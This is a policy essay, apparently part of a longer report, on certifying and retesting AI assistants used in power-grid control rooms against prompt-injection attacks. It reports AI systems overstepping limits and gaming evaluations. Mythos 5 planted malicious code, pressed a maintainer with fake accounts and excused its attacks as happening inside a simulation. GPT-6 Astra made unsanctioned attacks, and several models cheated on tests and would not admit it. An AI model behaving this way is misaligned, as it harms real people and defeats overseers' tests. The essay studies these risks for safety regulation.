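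If he sent the phrase in all 1,000 messages, the utility could expect almost one serious event a year instead of one in 10,000 years. But somebody would presumably notice hundreds of strange proposals long before then.

An attack-cost threshold handles adaptive attackers better, because it assumes that an attacker who spends enough will find an attack that works. The regulator can then work out how many such attackers it can tolerate. If each one sends five emails before the utility blocks them, each has about a 0.45% chance of causing a serious event. To stay within one event in 10,000 years, the utility could face only one such attacker every 45 years. The attack cost would have to be high enough to deter everyone else.

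Nobody has good data on how many people would spend $100,000, or $1 million, to attack a particular grid. A regulator could get a rough estimate from intelligence agencies, and could rely on it less by strengthening the other barriers. If the utility blocked each attacker after one email and had an interlock that failed only 1 time in 1,000, it could tolerate about one successful searcher a year without any improvement in the model, as long as the searcher could not find an order that defeats both the approver and the interlock.

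## How long a pass stays valid and who should judge it

All these calculations apply to one version of a model, in one installation, against attacks the testers knew about. A pass can become invalid if the model, the installation or the known attacks change.

The developer may update the model, and a newer version is not always more robust. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, reports attack success rates of 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1, and advises testing each new version. Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, so it is more certain that the rate rose from Fable 5 than by how much.

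The installation can also change while the model stays the same. A utility might let the assistant open attachments, or stop requiring an operator's approval. In the control-room calculation, removing the approver cut the model's tolerable failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, so a model that had barely passed would now fail. Some changes are harder to notice because nobody touches the software. If the assistant starts making 600 proposals a day instead of 200 and the same operators check them, they have a third of the time for each one and may miss far more than 1 wrong proposal in 10.

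A pass can become invalid overnight if someone finds an attack phrase that works and posts it online, even if the utility and the supplier have changed nothing.

### Keeping an approval current

The simplest remedy is to give each pass an expiry date. Most British cars more than three years old must pass a safety test every year, and Common Criteria security certificates are normally valid for five years. The right interval for an AI model depends on how fast new attacks appear.

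Suppose that attacks good enough to defeat the model appear at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and that each retest finds any new ones and the supplier fixes them at once. The chance that none has appeared t years after a test is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the T years between tests gives the share of the time for which the pass is still good. The share for which it has lapsed is therefore:

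L = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If one such attack appears a year on average, the results are:

| Time between tests | Share of the time for which the pass has lapsed |
| --- | --- |
| 5 years | 80% |
| 1 year | 37% |
| 3 months | 12% |
| 1 month | 4% |

A five-year certificate would be almost worthless at that rate. The private certification AIUC-1 includes quarterly retesting, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*. Quarterly retesting looks much better, but even 12% understates the risk, because an attacker who finds a new attack will use it before the next test.

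Retesting after defined changes deals with updates more directly. The payment-card industry combines the two methods. Its rules require many companies that handle card data to have testers attack their systems at least once a year and after any significant change.

"Significant" is hard to define. If each of ten updates raises a model's failure rate by 10%, no single update looks alarming, but together they multiply the rate by about 2.6. A retest should therefore compare the new version with the one that passed, not just with the one before it. The utility also has to know when the model has changed, so the supplier must give each version its own name and not alter the model without changing the name.

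If every change triggered a full test, suppliers would put off security fixes. The US Food and Drug Administration partly addresses this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting a manufacturer submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. Once the agency has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A grid regulator could similarly let a supplier install a security fix after a short test and complete the full test within, say, 30 days.

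Continuous monitoring could reveal a new attack within hours, and NIST regards Vassilev's proof as support for this approach. But monitoring is getting harder. Developers typically have one AI model read another's actions and the reasoning it writes as it plans them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, based on pre-release tests. Monitoring would also show a utility only the attacks tried on its own assistant.

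Incident reports can warn everyone else. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the White House's AI task force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. A State Department spokesman attributed the order to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

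That order is addressed to AI companies, but a utility may be the first to notice an attack on its assistant. Reports of near misses would probably be the most useful, such as a forged email that led the assistant to propose something dangerous, which the operator rejected. A utility has little reason to volunteer such a report if it expects an audit to follow. American aviation solved a similar problem in the 1970s by letting pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly.

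### Why suspension can be dangerous

Each of these methods needs a consequence when a pass lapses. The obvious one is to disconnect the model, but doing that on a power grid may be harder than grounding an aircraft. When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, the planes were safe on the ground and most airlines had others to fly. A grid, however, has to keep running, and the staff who could run it without the assistant may have left.

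California's grid operator uses AI agents to check more than 500 planned outages a night in under eight minutes. At five minutes per outage, a person would need about 42 hours to do the same work. The operator could postpone some outages, but delaying maintenance carries its own risks.

Whether the utility should disconnect the assistant therefore depends on how risky it is to work without it that day. In the earlier example, a phrase produced a dangerous proposal 90% of the time, which gave each email a 0.09% chance of causing a serious event. An attacker who sends five of these emails a day creates a daily risk of about 0.45%. If working without the assistant creates a risk of 0.01% on a quiet Sunday but 1% during a storm, the utility should disconnect it on the Sunday and might be right to keep it during the storm.

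A rule that suspends a model automatically also gives attackers a way to disable it. An attacker could publish a jailbreak the evening before a storm, and the regulator would then suspend the assistant. If several neighbouring utilities use the same model, they would all lose it in the same hour, just when they would normally help each other.

An approval can avoid this all-or-nothing choice by listing smaller steps in advance. The utility could first stop the assistant from reading outside emails, which would block the attacker's phrase but still let operators search their logs with the assistant. If that were not enough, the utility could make the connection read-only or go back to an earlier version of the model. Going back helps only if the update introduced the weakness and the supplier still offers the old version.

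The last step is to work without the model. A regulator could make the pass conditional on each crew running one shift a month without it. A utility that could not manage a quiet shift without the model could not suspend it safely, and so should not have received the pass.

### Four possible judges

Somebody has to decide when a pass has lapsed. The candidates differ in what they can see, what they know, who pays them and what a mistake would cost them:

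| Judge | Access | Skill | Independence | Liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Everything about the model, little about the facility | Best on the model | Weakest | Usually capped by contract |
| Paid auditor | Whatever the client allows | Varies widely | Depends on the client for fees | Mainly to the client |
| Government institute | The model before release, by agreement | Good on models, limited on facilities | No sales to protect, but open to political pressure | Largely immune |
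| Facility's operator | Everything about the facility, little about the model | Best on the facility | Has already chosen the product | Bears part of the damage |

A developer judging whether its own model passes has the same advantages and conflicts of interest as when it applies its own scaling policy. It has even less reason to be strict when the model will be used in someone else's control room, because software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at about a year's fees.

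The facility's operator has the most to lose of the four, although courts have often spared utilities from paying for the public's losses. Nuclear operators are more exposed, since most countries with nuclear plants hold them liable for an accident whoever caused it. That gives them a strong reason to ask suppliers for good evidence. But few operators can competently test a language model by attacking it, and one that has spent two years installing an assistant will want it to pass.

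A government institute can supply the missing skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations before its public release, with the filters against cyberattacks switched off so that testers could see what the model would attempt. The model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A utility could not have arranged that test, and a developer might not have published the result. But AISI has also erred, by giving Mythos 5 the internet access that the model misused in July.

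The American institute formally has similar access. CGTN (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government evaluate their new models before release. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that a voluntary framework from the summer allows up to 30 days for such tests. That is a short time to test a model against a demanding threshold. At ten minutes each, the 30,000 trials in the control-room example would take about 30 people working full time for the month.

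The institute, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is "tiny", has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two officials there. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

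This arrangement could improve coordination, but the White House is also trying to speed up the use of AI. A tester who answers to the White House may find it harder to publish an unwelcome result, and utilities could not act on the result if they never saw it. A utility also could not easily sue over a careless test, because American law largely protects the government from claims about its officials' policy judgements.

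No candidate is strong on everything, which again favours splitting the work. An institute could test each new model version for all its users, and the plant's regulator could weigh the results together with the operator's evidence about the plant. An auditor could check that the installation matches the one the regulator approved, which takes less skill than attacking a model.

### The White House accord and its auditors

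The United States has instead given outside auditors a much larger role in checking the developers themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord with four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, including whether they enter computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent external "auditor or evaluator" should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord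 creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

The September text had no dates. The companies agreed some at a meeting with the task force on 3 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Deadline | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the internal team, appoint the outside auditor and publish a timetable for introducing technical controls |
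| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and aim to hold the board committee's review |

The wording is weakest for the board review, which the companies only "will aim to" hold by the deadline, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors' work has no due date, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and receive the first report two years later without missing a deadline.

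The order of the dates is also awkward, because each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor will check. Hiring early lets the auditor point out gaps, but a company may be tempted to ask the auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would then be judging its own work.

Desai raises this conflict and several other omissions. The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire accountants to confirm that its staff had followed their procedures, while another hired specialists to attack its model for three months, and both would have kept their promise. These gaps are real, though Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments, and stricter qualifications would probably bring her business.

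*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The developer chooses the auditor, and a firm that plans 50 hours of attacks can quote a much lower price than one that plans 2,000. The cheaper firm is also less likely to find problems that would embarrass the developer.

Financial auditing had this problem for decades. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year, after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, and by creating a board to inspect the auditors. The accord includes no similar ban or inspection board.

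Liability is unlikely to fill the gap. In a case decided in 1931, a lender had relied on an auditor's certificate for a rubber importer that turned out to be insolvent. The New York court that would later reject Julius Strauss's claim held that the lender could not recover for the auditor's negligence alone, because it was not the auditor's client. American states now differ on this rule, but someone hurt in a blackout is even further removed from an AI company's auditor than that lender was from the importer's.

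For a grid operator, the main limitation is that the auditors assess a developer's own controls, not the assistant in a particular control room. Desai wants every report to state its scope, limits and main findings. An operator would also need to know which version of the model the auditor tested, and when.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a skilled and independent judge may get misleading results if the model can tell that it is being tested. American regulators revealed a similar problem in 2015, when they announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory tests and reduce their emissions only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

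The UK institute's October findings show that recognising a test, or claiming to, does not always make a model behave better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated in simulations the July incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. In the recreations, the model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation.

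It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. So at least some of the time, the belief that nothing was real looks more like an excuse for the attacks than their cause. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other developers' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right for a deployment gate. A developer should not be able to dismiss a failure by saying the model knew it was being tested, because the same model might wrongly decide that a live control room is a test too.

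Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the recreated scenario, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An improvement due to training should carry over to real use, but one due to test awareness may disappear once the model is connected to a real system.

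The effect on a pass can be large. Let s be the share of trials in which the model recognises the test and behaves well only for that reason. Those trials reveal nothing about real use, so a clean record of n trials is worth only n(1 − s), and the rule of three becomes:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / (n(1 − s))

If the control-room assistant completes 30,000 trials without a failure but recognises 90% of them as tests, only 3,000 count. Those 3,000 support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. Testers would need 300,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that the assistant meets the limit, and no number would be enough if it recognised every trial.

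The testers also have to estimate s. They can count how often the model mentions a test in its reasoning, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it, and a developer could train it to stop mentioning tests. Asking the model is also unreliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK institute checked five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

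A better approach is to make the test hard to recognise. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU began testing cars' emissions on ordinary roads. A utility can do something similar in shadow mode by having a copy of the assistant read real mail mixed with hostile emails written by skilled testers. The copy would see the same logs, suppliers and spelling mistakes as the live assistant, so it would have few clues that an email was a test. Only the utility can provide those conditions, which is a good reason to give it a part in judging the model, even if someone else writes the attacks.

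## What gates cost and which models escape them

A test that uses a utility's own mail may take months, and the operators have to work without the assistant until it ends. Critics of strict gates argue that such delays can do more harm than they prevent, because the utility forgoes the savings and safety the AI would have brought, while attackers can use a new model the day it comes out.

A simple calculation shows when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose a tool is worth B a month, testing delays it by d months, and it then stays in service for Y years. Suppose also that testing lowers the yearly chance of a blackout by Δ, and that a blackout would cost H. The gate is worth the delay if:

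Δ × H × Y > B × d

For a tool worth $200,000 a month, a six-month delay for testing costs $1.2 million. If the tool then runs for five years and a blackout would cost $1 billion, testing pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a blackout by more than about 1 in 4,200. That seems achievable for an assistant that proposes switching orders, but it is impossible for a tool that writes outage texts, because that tool can't cause a blackout.

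The critics have a stronger case when the tool itself protects the grid. If an AI that detects intruders would lower the yearly chance of a blackout by 1 in 1,000, going six months without it adds $500,000 in expected damage, and the test has to prevent that much more damage to justify the delay. How much this matters depends on how much AI helps defenders today.

### Attackers without a gate

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use programs that let an AI agent find and exploit weaknesses with little supervision. Developers built these programs for security testers, but criminals now run them on cheap open models or on better models, buying access from illegal resellers. The most prominent program, Artex, was reportedly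 used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had used AI since at least October in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). That week CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI named two sectors, government and law enforcement, which the American definition of critical infrastructure includes. These warnings describe real incidents, but they do not establish that an AI agent had reached the controls of a power grid. The headline claim in NCSC's *Cyber chief* is a forecast that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

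Attackers also get better models quickly. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer found that it could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If a gate took six months, attackers could have a comparable model before defenders were allowed to use theirs.

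However, much of the help that AI gives defenders needs no connection to equipment. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A gate on high-stakes integration would not apply to a model that searches source code in an office, because that model cannot open a breaker.

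The gate would delay tools that act on the operational network, such as one that automatically disconnects an infected controller, but these tools would not be ready even without the gate. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. In a water plant, for example, an attacker loses nothing if their agent crashes a pump controller, but a utility whose agent does the same may cut off a town's water.

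The NCSC also found that the attackers' agents exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that basic good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents are noisy enough to detect easily, though later versions may be stealthier. For now, a small water company would gain more from replacing its default passwords than from skipping a gate on defensive AI. The critics' argument will be stronger if attacks get quieter and automated defences become reliable.

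### What approval costs

Nobody has measured what a robustness gate would cost a small utility, because no such gate exists. The published costs of other approval regimes give some idea, although most are forecasts.

Congress tightened the American registration and vetting rules for dangerous pathogens in 2001 and 2002. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) found that laboratories then needed roughly two to five times as much funding for each published paper. The laws were probably not the only cause. The government also increased funding sharply after the anthrax letters of 2001, and a field that suddenly receives much more money may well publish less per dollar.

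The Defense Department estimated what its cybersecurity certification would cost suppliers, and the European Commission did the same for the AI Act in 2021:

| Requirement | Cost | Type of figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American rules on dangerous pathogens | Two to five times the funding per paper | Measured, with other likely causes |
| Outside assessment of a small defence supplier | About $105,000 every three years | Forecast |
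| Outside assessment of a larger defence supplier | About $118,000 every three years | Forecast |
| Compliance and checks for one high-risk system under the EU AI Act | €9,000 to €14,500 | Forecast |
| A new quality management system under that Act | €193,000 to €330,000 | Forecast |

The small defence supplier would pay almost nine-tenths as much as the larger one, which is a far heavier burden relative to its income. A robustness test would have the same problem, because attacking a model takes as long whether it serves a village or a city. The 30,000 trials in the control-room example would take 5,000 hours and cost $750,000 at $150 an hour. To cover this, a water company with 3,000 customers would have to charge each of them $250. If 500 utilities used the same model and shared one test, each would pay $1,500, plus the cost of checking its own installation.

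Acting late also costs money. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from American networks, years after a House committee had warned about it. The House chairs cite this as a reason to act earlier on AI models. The comparison is imperfect because replacing a model does not require removing hardware from radio towers, but the chairs point out that a model can be much harder to find than network equipment.

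### Models that a developer's gate cannot reach

A utility that can't afford an approved product can download an open-weight model instead. It then runs the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and nobody repairs the model when a new attack appears. A rule that binds only developers has no effect on this utility.

Some safeguards are trained into the model and come with the download, but they are easy to remove. The House committees put the cost of removing them from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars of computing. An owner can also weaken them by accident through fine-tuning, as Qi and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* A laboratory that trained a downloaded model on its own harmless protocols might end up with one that refuses fewer dangerous requests.

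An operator may not know which model it has. A supplier can adapt an open-weight model, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. Cloud companies do not necessarily evaluate the models they offer. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that Microsoft's documentation describes models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, as not "evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves the assessment to the customer. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish good practice for testing such models in the cloud, but this would help only the utilities that rent them through a cloud service.

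### A ban by country of origin

The November report came from Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the two committees. They examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor, used Chinese open-weight models. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

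The chairs found that such models were already widespread in the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Much of this use was hard to track. The chairs also warned that the models' behaviour and security could differ from those of American models in ways that ordinary tests might miss.

Their 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. They also call for an American open-weight alternative, systematic tests of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.

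Examples from a lodging company and a food delivery company are weak evidence about control rooms. Mark Montgomery, a security expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that utilities, like other companies, would ignore security to save money upfront. This is plausible, but still a prediction.

A gate by origin asks who developed a model and which government can give that developer orders. A gate by tested robustness asks how the model behaves under attack, whoever built it. They can give opposite answers:

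| Model | Gate by origin | Gate by tested robustness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American model that is easy to mislead | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese model that resists attack well | Fail | Pass |
| Chinese model with a secret trigger | Fail | Probably pass |
| American product built on a renamed Chinese model | Pass, unless someone traces it | Depends on the result |

The possibility of a secret trigger is the best reason to consider a model's origin at all. Tests can easily miss such a trigger, so a buyer may reasonably refuse a supplier whose government might order it to add one. The United States reasoned similarly in 2024 when it banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Just Security notes that the decision rested on Russia's legal power over the company, not on how well the software worked.

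A model's country of origin is a poor substitute for a robustness test. American models differ widely in how hard they are to break, and a ban on Chinese models would leave a utility free to choose the weakest American one. Just Security argues for published tests first, then standards for every model, with restrictions based on the results. It expects no current Chinese model to come close to passing. If so, test-based standards would exclude many of the same models as a ban for now, and would also exclude weak American ones.

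Just Security also objects that a ban cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. This is a serious problem for a ban on distribution, but less so for the chairs' proposal, which concerns use. A government can order a utility to stop running a model even if copies remain on the internet. It still has to find out that the utility is running the model, so the bill of materials may be at least as important as the ban.

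### Does a pass breed false confidence?

Another objection is that a certificate may make people less careful. In the control-room calculation, the operator misses 1 wrong proposal in 10. If he trusts a certified assistant so much that he misses 5 in 10, the risk rises fivefold. If the gate had also halved the model's failure rate, the risk would still be two and a half times what it was before.

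Economists have debated a similar effect in cars since Peltzman (1975), in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, concluded that drivers cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving less carefully. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, later found that seat belts saved lives and found no significant sign of riskier driving. People therefore do not necessarily waste a real safety improvement. But a seat belt works whether or not the driver understands its limits, whereas a robustness certificate may cover attacks that nobody uses any more.

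The danger is greatest when buyers misunderstand what an assessor checked. The French company PIP secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone and sold them with a CE mark. An outside body had certified the company's quality system, but hundreds of thousands of women had reason to think someone had checked the implants themselves.

AI buyers often have no better information. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objects that safety claims about AI still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A utility that heard a model had been tested under this framework could not know whether the tests covered prompt injection.

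This is a good argument against a bare "pass", but having no gate does not make operators cautious, because they also come to trust an untested assistant that has worked well for a year. A certificate could list the model version, the permissions it covers, the attacker's assumed budget and the most successful attack. An operator who reads that malicious emails misled the assistant once in 3,000 attempts has a reason to keep checking its work.

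### Making gates cheaper and harder to avoid

Supporters of gates can answer much of the objection about delay by making the requirements depend on the degree of connection. A read-only tool that looks for intruders could start work once the utility had confirmed that it was read-only. If the tool later needed to isolate office laptops, the utility would test that function. Only a tool that could disconnect equipment in the plant would need the full attack test. The FBI's December advice similarly recommends automatic containment of AI attacks but human approval for payments, according to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. Payments call for more caution because money sent to a thief may never be recovered, whereas isolating a laptop by mistake causes about an hour of inconvenience.

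General tests of a model need not take long. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that he saw the American testing institute assess a DeepSeek model within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. Faster publication would shorten some delays without making any test easier. He estimates that the institute could run a robust testing operation for $60 million a year.

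To cover downloaded models, the rule has to bind the operator as well as the developer. The operator would declare every model connected to its equipment, including models inside other products, and show that each had passed testing for that use. The developer would still have to supply evidence where it could. If an open-weight model had no cooperative developer, the operator would have to get results from a public institute or pay for its own test. This would remove part of a free model's price advantage, which is reasonable if the price was low partly because nobody had tested the model.

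Supervised trials let a facility get some of the benefits before full approval. The US Food and Drug Administration has long allowed such trials for risky medical devices. The maker submits a plan for a trial on patients, and the trial can go ahead if an ethics committee approves it and the agency doesn't object within 30 days.

A grid regulator could similarly let the control-room assistant propose orders for ten unimportant breakers for three months. An operator would approve each order, and testers would send hostile emails throughout. The permission would end automatically unless the utility submitted the results, so the trial could not become permanent by default. Three months would still be too short to show how operators behave once they are used to the assistant. People watch a new tool closely, so the regulator would need to measure again a year later how many wrong proposals the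 operators miss.
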